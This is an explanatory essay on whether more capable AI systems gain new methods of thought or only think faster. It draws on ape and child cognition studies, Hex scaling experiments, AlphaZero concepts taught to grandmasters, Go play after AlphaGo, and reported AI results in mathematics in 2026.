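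Cantlon and Piantadosi show how a difference in degree, in this case in memory capacity, could give a learner a new method. To notice the pattern in ABAB, an animal has to hold four items in mind. They used a computer model to look for rules shorter than the sequences they describe. For very short sequences, such rules usually don't exist, so even an ideal learner can only memorise the sequence. Rules start to appear once memory holds more than four or five items, and the learner can then apply them to sequences it has never seen.

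People also learn simple rules much faster than apes. In one test, the subject finds food by choosing the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to get 90% right, while children aged three to five needed 203 and six-year-olds needed 96.

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right about brains and the same holds for machines, developers might get new methods just by building larger versions of existing AI systems. If Yudkowsky is right, developers would probably also need better algorithms.

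### Gains that happen only once

People landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but cleverer brains may explain only part of that difference. Yudkowsky points out that there are also many more people than chimpanzees, and that people can tell one another what they have learned, including in writing.

He considers a sceptic who says that our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, and that it can be crossed only once. He replies that people may be only slightly past it, since they still have to explain their ideas in words, while AI systems could copy entire skills to one another. The sceptic could answer that most of the benefit comes from going from no sharing to a little. But then it is hard to explain why the printing press seems to have made such a difference to people who could already speak and write.

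A second possible threshold is generality. Chimpanzees apparently cannot understand the number thirty-seven, as people can. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so nothing smarter exists. Yudkowsky finds this idea less convincing, because many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, though they could in principle do the calculations by hand.

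He accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds but is "extremely skeptical" that none remain. People can't, for example, add hardware to their brains or rewrite their own mental software. Either ability could plausibly mark another threshold, but crossing it might not bring a gain as large as the one that separated us from chimpanzees.

### Cumulative culture

Many anthropologists and psychologists give culture most of the credit. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines cumulative culture as the process by which people improve tools, ideas and customs over generations, eventually producing things that no one could invent alone. It compares this to a ratchet because people keep each useful improvement and build on it. People can also lose these improvements. Researchers think that Tasmanians lost some complex tools because of changes in their population.

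The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations, as Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes. Accumulated knowledge can give one group a decisive advantage over another even if their brains are no different. The companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example.

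A team led by the psychologist Michael Tomasello gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the children did better only at social learning. On tasks about the physical world, they performed much like the chimpanzees. But the tests may be poor at detecting differences in general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored about as well as the apes on the same tests.

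In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave chimpanzees and children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The chimpanzees got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got increasingly attractive stickers.

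The researchers gave the box to four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, for 30 hours per group, and only one chimpanzee reached the third stage. They also gave it to eight groups of three- and four-year-olds for two and a half hours per group, and 15 of the 35 children reached that stage. The children taught one another ("push that button there"), copied one another and gave away stickers, and every child who reached the third stage had benefited from at least one of these behaviors. The chimpanzees did not teach or voluntarily share food, and adding animals that the researchers had trained to solve the box did little to help the others.

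Dean and colleagues concluded that this social behaviour was responsible for the children's success, but they had not tested children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) did so with the same box in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*. Nine of 35 children reached the third stage alone within 20 minutes, compared with 15 who worked in groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Groups mainly helped children get started. Nineteen of the children working alone failed the first stage, compared with 8 of those in groups.

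The two experiments make the cultural explanation look incomplete. A quarter of the children working alone did in 20 minutes what only one chimpanzee in 33 did in 30 hours, so the children had some advantage that didn't depend on help during the task. It may have been cleverness, or just experience with buttons and dials, which is a product of culture.

### Whether people have crossed the last threshold

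Some animals may also have cumulative culture. Homing pigeons, for instance, learn routes from one another and gradually improve them. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) therefore argue that human culture is special because it is open-ended.

The anthropologist Eli Elster illustrates the idea in The Conversation. Chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones could learn from one another which stones work best, but they would eventually reach the limit of what a handheld stone can do. People tied a stick to the stone and made a hammer. That invention made many others possible, because people could then use handles for cutting, throwing and painting.

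If open-endedness is the important threshold, there may be no comparable threshold above it. A machine might explore the same possibilities as people much faster, with more memory and more copies of itself, but it would differ from them only in degree. DragonGod, a user of the forum LessWrong, defended a similar view. Like David Deutsch, DragonGod held that people are "universal learners" who can grasp anything given enough time.

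One commenter replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 is a universal learner. If there is no clear point at which people become universal learners, universality may be a matter of degree, and a machine could have more of it. Another argued that, in evolutionary terms, humans built civilisations almost as soon as they were clever enough to. We may therefore be close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, just as the first animals to crawl onto land were probably bad at living there. This is a good reason to expect room for improvement, but the improvement could consist of doing the same things much better.

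### Longer chains of thought and larger groups

Culture lets people combine the work of many minds, but Yudkowsky thinks they do this badly. He compares the value of adding thinkers with the value of adding sequential steps, which he calls "serial causal depth". Nobody could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity, so doubling the number of researchers in the eleventh century would not have produced computers by the sixteenth.

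Neurons fire so slowly that a thought lasting one second can have only about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons work in parallel. Yudkowsky estimates that a human conversation running nonstop for 150,000 years, with one statement every five seconds, would contain about a trillion statements. A single processor from 2013 could perform a hundred times that many sequential operations in a day, though each operation is much simpler than a statement.

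Even so, he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. He doesn't consider sped-up humans superintelligent, and he notes that humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons of any species.

Yudkowsky's main example of how poorly people combine their efforts is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played against "the World" over the internet in 1999. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and several strong young players advising them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and acknowledged that this substantially weakened the evidence.

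The game is also a poor guide to what a group of AI systems could do. The World team could not give every voter the skill of its best player, but developers can copy an AI system exactly, so a group of copies would at least be able to understand one another's suggestions.

### How wide the human range is

The brains of the least and most intelligent people are almost identical in design, so some writers conclude that humans cover only a small part of the range of possible intelligence. On this view, AI would pass from below the least able person to above the most able one almost at once.

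Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects that inference with an analogy. In a yard full of rocket cars that all look alike, some barely move because of a broken fuel tank, and an afternoon's repairs would make a slow one fast. But someone building a car from scratch can't expect it to become a rocket car soon after it reaches the speed of the broken ones, because the broken cars, unlike the new one, already contain nearly all the design work.

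People may similarly be better and worse copies of one design. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, people's abilities would vary widely even if a better brain were very hard to design. In the discussion below the post, Grace says that machines are likely to far exceed people, but she objects to using the similarity of human brains to predict how quickly this will happen.

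Small physical differences can accompany large differences in achievement. John von Neumann's brain does not seem to have been much larger than average. Scientific output is also very unequal. According to Lotka's law, a rule of thumb from the 1920s, the number of scientists who publish a given number of papers falls roughly with the square of that number. For every hundred who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and about one publishes ten. But paper counts are a crude measure of ability, because they also depend on funding, luck and collaborators.

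Individual discoveries show more clearly what exceptional ability adds. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, by the programmer Steve Newman, reports a common view among physicists that someone else would eventually have found Einstein's special theory of relativity, because experiments already pointed towards it. Physicists did not need the general theory to explain the observations of the time, and it might have come much later without him. Einstein therefore saved time, possibly a lot of it. Thousands of physicists have since learned the theory, though few could have discovered it. No chimpanzee could learn it, so the gap between Einstein and other physicists seems different in kind from the gap between people and chimpanzees.

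### How small advantages compound

Newman models how modest differences in ability can lead to large differences in results. A programmer who plans a project badly may need twice as many steps, and if each step also takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have more levels of planning, so the differences multiply further. A twofold disadvantage at each of five levels would make the work take 32 times as long.

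The same reasoning applies to reliability. Suppose a task has 500 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.7% chance of success (0.99<sup>500</sup>). A worker who is right 99.9% of the time has a 61% chance. The second worker is less than 1% more likely to get any given step right, but about 92 times as likely to complete the task successfully.

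If both workers can tell at the end whether they have failed, and can then start again, the first will need about 152 attempts on average and the second fewer than two. The first worker could therefore keep up by working 92 times faster. But if the task had 5,000 steps, the first worker would have to work more than 10<sup>19</sup> times faster, so in practice that worker could not complete it.

This difference depends on mistakes staying hidden. If both workers notice each mistake immediately and repeat only that step, they need almost the same number of steps for the shorter task, about 505 and 501 on average. A small gain in reliability is therefore most valuable where checking is hard, such as in a long argument without a proof checker or an experiment that fails months after the error.

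### What apes and people cannot show about machines

All the evidence for a leap in ability comes from one species, humans. Nobody can tell from a single case whether such leaps are common, or whether another is possible beyond the human level.

Our ancestors' brains and populations grew over the same long period in which they developed language and teaching, and each of these changes made the others more useful. Biologists can't go back and vary one while keeping the rest fixed. AI developers can come closer to this by giving the same system more time or running more copies of it.

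Living minds also don't form a single scale that could be extended to machines. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that differences between species may have different causes from differences within a species, and they make no claim about differences within a species. A line from a chimpanzee through an average person to Einstein therefore joins two differences that may have little in common, and it doesn't measure how far beyond Einstein a machine would be.

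A language model learns from a written record that took people thousands of years to accumulate, so it doesn't have to repeat the step from isolated minds to shared knowledge. Its size also isn't limited by the birth canal, and its energy supply isn't limited by how much a body can eat.

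## Experiments on whether a stronger system is only a faster one

Developers can test whether a stronger AI system is only a faster one by letting a weaker system compute for longer, without otherwise changing it, and seeing whether it catches up. If it does, extra time can make up for the difference in ability. If it stops improving before then, the stronger system can do something that the weaker one can't do even with more time, at least over the range tested.

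Researchers have also searched game-playing systems for concepts that people lack and tried to teach those concepts to people. These experiments examine whether a stronger system uses ideas the weaker one doesn't have.

### Time to think, for a machine

Developers use training compute to build an AI system. The finished system uses test-time compute to work on the problems it is given, which is its equivalent of time to think. With more test-time compute, a chess program can examine more continuations before moving, and a language model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers or attempt the same problem many times.

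Suppose a system makes repeated attempts at 100 problems, and a reliable checker recognises every correct answer. On each attempt, the system has a 50% chance of solving each of the first 40 problems, a 1% chance of solving each of the next 30, and no chance of solving the last 30.

| Attempts at each problem | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 43 |
| 100 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
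| 1,000,000 | 70 |

The first thousand attempts more than triple the score, and the rest add nothing. A stronger system with even a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of the last 30 problems would solve nearly all of them within a thousand attempts, and the weaker one could never match it. In a real experiment, a flat curve is less conclusive, because a tiny chance of success can look the same as none.

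Without a checker, the system has to choose among its own answers, commonly by taking the most frequent one. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, more attempts make it more likely to submit the wrong one. Extra time may therefore not help, even with problems the system often solves.

### An exchange rate in the game of Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far thinking time could replace training in programs that play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The game suits the experiment because researchers can make it harder by enlarging the board, and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine, which gives a fixed standard for comparison.

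Jones trained about 200 neural networks using the AlphaZero method, in which a system learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves, a search looks ahead from the promising ones and usually finds a better one, and training then adjusts the network to suggest that move next time. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and rated them by playing them against one another.

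Once a network had begun to improve, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points, until the network's play was close to perfect. A player with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so perfect play on a nine-by-nine board took over 100,000 times as much compute as on a three-by-three board.

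Jones then varied how many positions the search examined before each move, from 1 to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same strength, so a player with a hundredth of the training compute needed about 225 times as much search. Under Achille and Soatto's theorem, each useful bit of learning halves the search, so a tenfold increase in training was equivalent to just under four bits.

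Within this range, a weaker player could match a stronger one by searching more positions, but the range was narrow. At this trade-off between search and training, going from 1 position to 512 could replace at most about a 200-fold difference in training. Each network's strength also followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, rising and then levelling off. The best networks levelled off at perfect play, which more search cannot improve.

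Jones noticed that a simpler game produces the same two-thirds win rate. Suppose two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. The player with more draws wins two-thirds of the time, because each draw is equally likely to be the highest. Hex players may have a pool of strategies that grows with their compute, and win by having the best one. In that case a stronger player would simply have had more tries. Jones presented this as an intriguing match that could be a coincidence.

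Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had reached a key insight, but found none. This fits a quantitative gain, although many small insights arriving at different times could also produce a smooth curve. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. All three games have exact rules and a clear winner, so they are a limited guide to research, where it may be hard to tell whether an idea is good.

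### Where more thinking stops helping language models

Language models also do better on many problems when they think for longer, but the performance of current models levels off relatively quickly as they get more test-time compute. Genewein and colleagues judge that these models have fairly limited room to improve this way, and conclude that longer thinking alone would not turn a system at the level of a typical person into a superintelligence. How soon performance levels off depends on the task, and recent tests of very easy questions show a large difference between text and images.

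In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from leading companies 544 questions that people find straightforward. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers chose questions partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to get them wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks.

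The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in four was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed all four times. The difference was much larger for some models in a group of twelve that included weaker ones. All twelve scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough, but the lowest score when all four were required was 18.6%.

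Extra time should help with many of these errors. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right each time, it would be right four times in a row about 89% of the time. That is not far above the best models' average, so occasional slips could explain much of their shortfall. Answering each question three times and taking the majority answer would cut the model's error rate from 3% to about 0.3%.

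However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because a model can reason only about what it has picked up from the picture. If it has missed one of the mugs, a longer chain of reasoning will still start from the wrong number.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in a larger set of visual tasks, using 2,876 short questions on skills such as reading text in images and following moving objects. Its developers removed ambiguous questions and checked that each picture contained the evidence for its answer, so that errors would mostly reflect poor perception rather than a misunderstood question.

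In these cases people are the stronger system. If a model kept misreading the picture, thinking a thousand times faster would only make it give the same wrong answer sooner. A tool might solve the problem, for example if the model wrote a program that enlarged each part of the image and counted the mugs separately. As in LeCun's example of the rewired optic nerve, a system may be able to do with tools what it can't do without them.

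### Turning thinking time into ability

All these comparisons keep the system fixed while it thinks. AlphaZero's training method shows how a system can go further by learning from its own extra thinking, because each round of training gives the next search better suggestions to start from. Jones's networks went from random moves to perfect play this way, taking just under three hours on the nine-by-nine board with a single graphics card.

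Genewein and colleagues describe a similar process for language models. Developers could use a lot of test-time compute to get better answers than a model usually gives, then train the next model on those answers. The new model would start at the level the old one reached only with the extra compute.

This depends on recognising which answers are better. In Hex, the result of the game shows that. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained repeatedly on its own output without careful selection stops improving and may get worse.

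A flat curve for a fixed system doesn't set a limit on what its developers could achieve by retraining it. A mathematician given a thousand years would learn from each attempt, so the fairest comparison with a person would use an AI system that can also keep learning.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best-known example of a machine producing a strange idea is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. But one surprising move doesn't prove that a machine has a new concept, because a long enough search might find a strong move without using any general idea.

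In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for general ideas in the chess version of AlphaZero. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help solve new problems. This definition is useful because it excludes a lucky move that helps in only one position.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a set of weights for those numbers, so that the weighted total would be high in positions where the concept was present. To find candidates without deciding in advance what to look for, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered. They then solved

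$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here *v* is the set of weights, *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the list of numbers after step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is the list after the same step of the worse line. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one at every step. Minimising the total size of the weights sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. For plans that prevent something from happening, the researchers reversed the inequality.

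Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. First they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Then they kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's own games than from patterns in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both stages.

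After fifty passes through a small set of teaching examples, the earlier version reached a level on the new positions that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of training by self-play.

The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The player then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles. Finally, the player tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

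| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, normally valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, normally valued at six points together. White is better after this sacrifice only because the pawn has advanced, and would otherwise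 be lost.

Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined these ideas in a new way, seeking a long-term advantage in a position where ordinary principles recommend something else. One grandmaster called part of another plan for the same concept "not natural". AlphaZero's concepts may therefore be new methods, but at least some consist of familiar parts.

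The experiment was small and had no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, so the second set may have been easier for some players. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them a particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for hidden ideas.

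Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess-playing neural network that reaches grandmaster level. They tested how accurately they could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activity in its layers. Accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold concepts that people lack, or familiar information in a form that the test couldn't detect.

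### What Go players learned from AI

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move KataGo would have chosen.

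By this measure, the quality of professional play improved comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee and strong programs became available in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Moves that made a sequence historically new scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index before the change, and about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

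Shin and colleagues found signs that players had done more than memorise the programs' recommendations. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched the program's choice, and the quality of the other 60% improved too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had entered a new sequence by move 21. The players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations.

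*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives stronger evidence than the timing alone that AI caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The article also reports that the overall improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

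Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect on how games begin, using 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. A map based on the first 50 moves showed that existing families of openings had expanded somewhat, but no new families had appeared. Players had broken more sharply with tradition without AI in the 1930s, when young professionals in Japan developed a set of radical openings.

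These findings are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, because players can begin a game in a traditional way and still play the rest of it much better. But they count against the idea that AI replaced the human understanding of Go with something completely foreign.

Human play may already have been moving in the same direction. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares human moves in games from the last 300 years with the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that taught itself. The program's choices matched the human moves more often in more recent games, and the match rate rose steeply after 2017.

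This gives some support to the time-multiplier view, since people might eventually have found many of the same moves. But the quality of their moves was nearly flat from 1950 to 2016, which suggests that it could have taken them a very long time. A forecaster who extended that trend would not have predicted the improvement of the next few years.

### What it means that people could learn these ideas

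In both games, people could use ideas that they had not found in centuries of play. The machines were therefore better at discovering ideas, at least some of which humans could understand. This is evidence of new methods, but it doesn't show that the machines could reach ideas that humans never could. Some of the world's best chess players apparently needed only a few dozen examples to improve, so how long people have failed to find an answer may be a poor guide to how quickly they could learn it.

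The chess experiment can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows, because its selection favoured concepts that were easy to teach. The grandmasters still missed 27 of the 51 puzzles after studying the solutions, and they did not improve on five of the concepts. Those five may have been too hard, or four puzzles may have been too few to learn from.

People who understand some of a machine's ideas may still play far worse than it does. Beheim reports that no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Players also have to recognise which idea fits a position and calculate the consequences within the time limit, and the machine does both better than people do.

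Games also make it unusually easy for people to learn from machines. Anyone can check a strategy by playing it, and experts are already skilled at learning from examples after years of practice. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare case in which strategies discovered by machines have changed how people solve problems.

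### The abstraction barrier

AlphaZero learned chess from its own games, but language models learn mainly from human writing. This may confine them to concepts people have already formed, a possibility Lerchner calls the "abstraction barrier."

Lerchner's argument is partly philosophical. A computer manipulates symbols, but according to Lerchner something that experiences the world must first connect those symbols to physical reality. People formed the concept of force by pushing, lifting and measuring things, and then wrote about it, while a language model takes the finished concept from the text. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI's rapid progress on tests may therefore reflect mastery of knowledge that people have already defined and checked, and that progress may slow beyond it.

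They also discuss a related argument by Neil Lawrence. People can process far more information in their heads than they can speak or write, so they have to compress it into concepts to communicate. Machines can exchange data much faster, so they may need broad concepts less, or may form quite different ones.

If the barrier exists, a language model could do a thousand years of reading and calculation without forming any new concepts, while a physicist who lived that long could still form them. The model might therefore never solve a problem that required a new concept. The time-multiplier view would then overestimate AI on problems where people had to invent new ways of thinking.

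Self-taught game programs are the most obvious counterexample to a general limit on machines. After the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, he said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from the rules and games against itself, beat that version 89–11, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts.

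A defender of the barrier can reply that the rules of Go supply its basic concepts, such as the stones, the board and the legal moves, and that a program can play out the consequences of any idea almost at once. Scientists studying nature have to discover the right things to measure. The game programs therefore show that machines can find new strategies within fixed rules, but not whether they can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world.

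Current language models also do more than imitate text. Developers now train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, much as AlphaZero learned. Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning by interaction, including from raw measurements, may be what it takes to overcome the barrier. This would change how a system gets its data but wouldn't require it to have experiences, so Lerchner's philosophical claim could be right without setting a practical limit.

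The barrier may also matter less if most discoveries combine existing concepts. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice combined familiar concepts, and current AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

### Learning from old texts

Genewein and colleagues predict that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would very probably fail to reach general relativity. Their thought experiment suggests a way to test the hypothesis. Researchers can train a model on texts from before a chosen year, then ask it for something that people discovered later.

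That seems likely, but it would be weak evidence of a limit peculiar to machines, because no person in 1680 could have reached general relativity just by reading, either. The theory took more than two centuries, during which thousands of people developed new mathematics, built better instruments and corrected one another's mistakes. A fairer test would let many copies of the model record their results, build on them and request new observations.

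A real test would also have less data than the imagined one, because far less writing survives from before Newton than goes into a modern model. A historical model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. Modern text could also leak into the training data through a new introduction to an old book or a misdated scan, and give the model the idea it is supposed to discover.

A later cut-off would make the results easier to interpret. A model trained on texts from before 1905 would have calculus, electromagnetism and reports of the experiments that pointed towards special relativity. If it worked out the theory, the strongest version of the abstraction barrier would be wrong. But other physicists could probably have worked out special relativity too, so a system that only reaches the next human idea sooner could also succeed. General relativity would be a harder test because it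 might have come much later without Einstein.

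## What AI's results in mathematics show

Mathematics involves almost no physical time. Nobody has to wait for wheat to grow or patients to recover, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. In the attempts model, that leaves only thinking time and the number of attempts, so mathematics comes close to isolating what faster or better thinking can achieve.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. By the end of November, AI had helped settle two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

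### Counting solved problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a year was four.

A machine can go on looking for a counterexample long after a person would give up, and a single one refutes a conjecture. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes AI's progress in mathematics as skewed towards counterexamples, but djbinder's figures don't support the explanation that AI is mainly good at finding them. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced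 math*, counted 78 counterexamples (21%) among the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026.

Ranking problems by how often papers mention them avoids asking anyone which ones matter, but papers mention a problem for many reasons. Researchers often cite a conjecture because their own theorem assumes it, even if hardly anyone is trying to prove it. Mentions are easier to count when a problem has a distinctive name than when every author describes it differently. One idea can settle several related problems, and each may count separately. The list also contains only questions that people have already asked, so a fruitful new question or a new theory earns no credit.

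ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance, using AI models to judge which of two problems matters more. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included proofs for 90 of the 500. The surge therefore doesn't depend on djbinder's ranking method.

Both lists leave out much of what people do well, which biases any comparison between AI and people. Mathematicians solve many problems soon after someone poses them, so those problems never become famous open problems.

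Longer lists of less famous problems have their own flaws. On the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of them had been solved years earlier. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, concludes that AI has probably accelerated mathematics but that the effect is hard to measure. The number of new preprints has doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that doesn't show how valuable they are.

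### From counts to a multiplier

Thirty-two problems in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the earlier record of four a year. But that record was exceptional, as people resolved fewer than 32 of these problems in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. That is less than one a year, and 64 a year is at least 70 times that average. The multiplier therefore differs more than fourfold depending on whether the record or the average is used for comparison.

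Neither figure predicts when the next problem will be solved. At 64 a year, the remaining 68 problems would all be solved in about 13 months, but these are the ones AI hasn't solved so far, so there is little reason to expect the same rate. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and got results on 372, or 9%. In *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the field's central question.

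AI may have saved decades on some of the 372 problems, but it has so far saved no time on most of the others, so a multiplier of 70 doesn't describe either group.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that all the conditions are met. Fifty variables can be set in about a quadrillion ways, and each additional variable doubles that number. Clever algorithms skip most of these combinations, but the time they need still grows exponentially.

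In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) states it, the hypothesis is that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps when there are *n* variables. Many other results about the difficulty of problems relied on it.

OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Apart from a much smaller factor, its algorithm needs at most

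$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The exponent grows with *n*, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. Whatever value of *c* someone proposes, the algorithm will take fewer than 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps once the puzzle is large enough.

"Large enough" here means far larger than any real puzzle. If the constant hidden in the *O* were 1, the exponent would still be about two-thirds of *n* for a puzzle with 10<sup>30</sup> variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions simply tries every possibility unless the puzzle has more than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The refutation overturned a belief about what is possible, but it doesn't help anyone solve an actual puzzle sooner.

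On 16 October, an internal Claude model at Anthropic found its own $2^{o(n)}$-time algorithm for 3-SAT, contradicting the exponential time hypothesis, which had stood for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model had no human input and produced 14 million tokens of output. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. At 100 tokens a minute, the rate *Situational Awareness* assumes for human thought, a person would take about 2,300 hours to produce that many tokens, or a little more than a working year.

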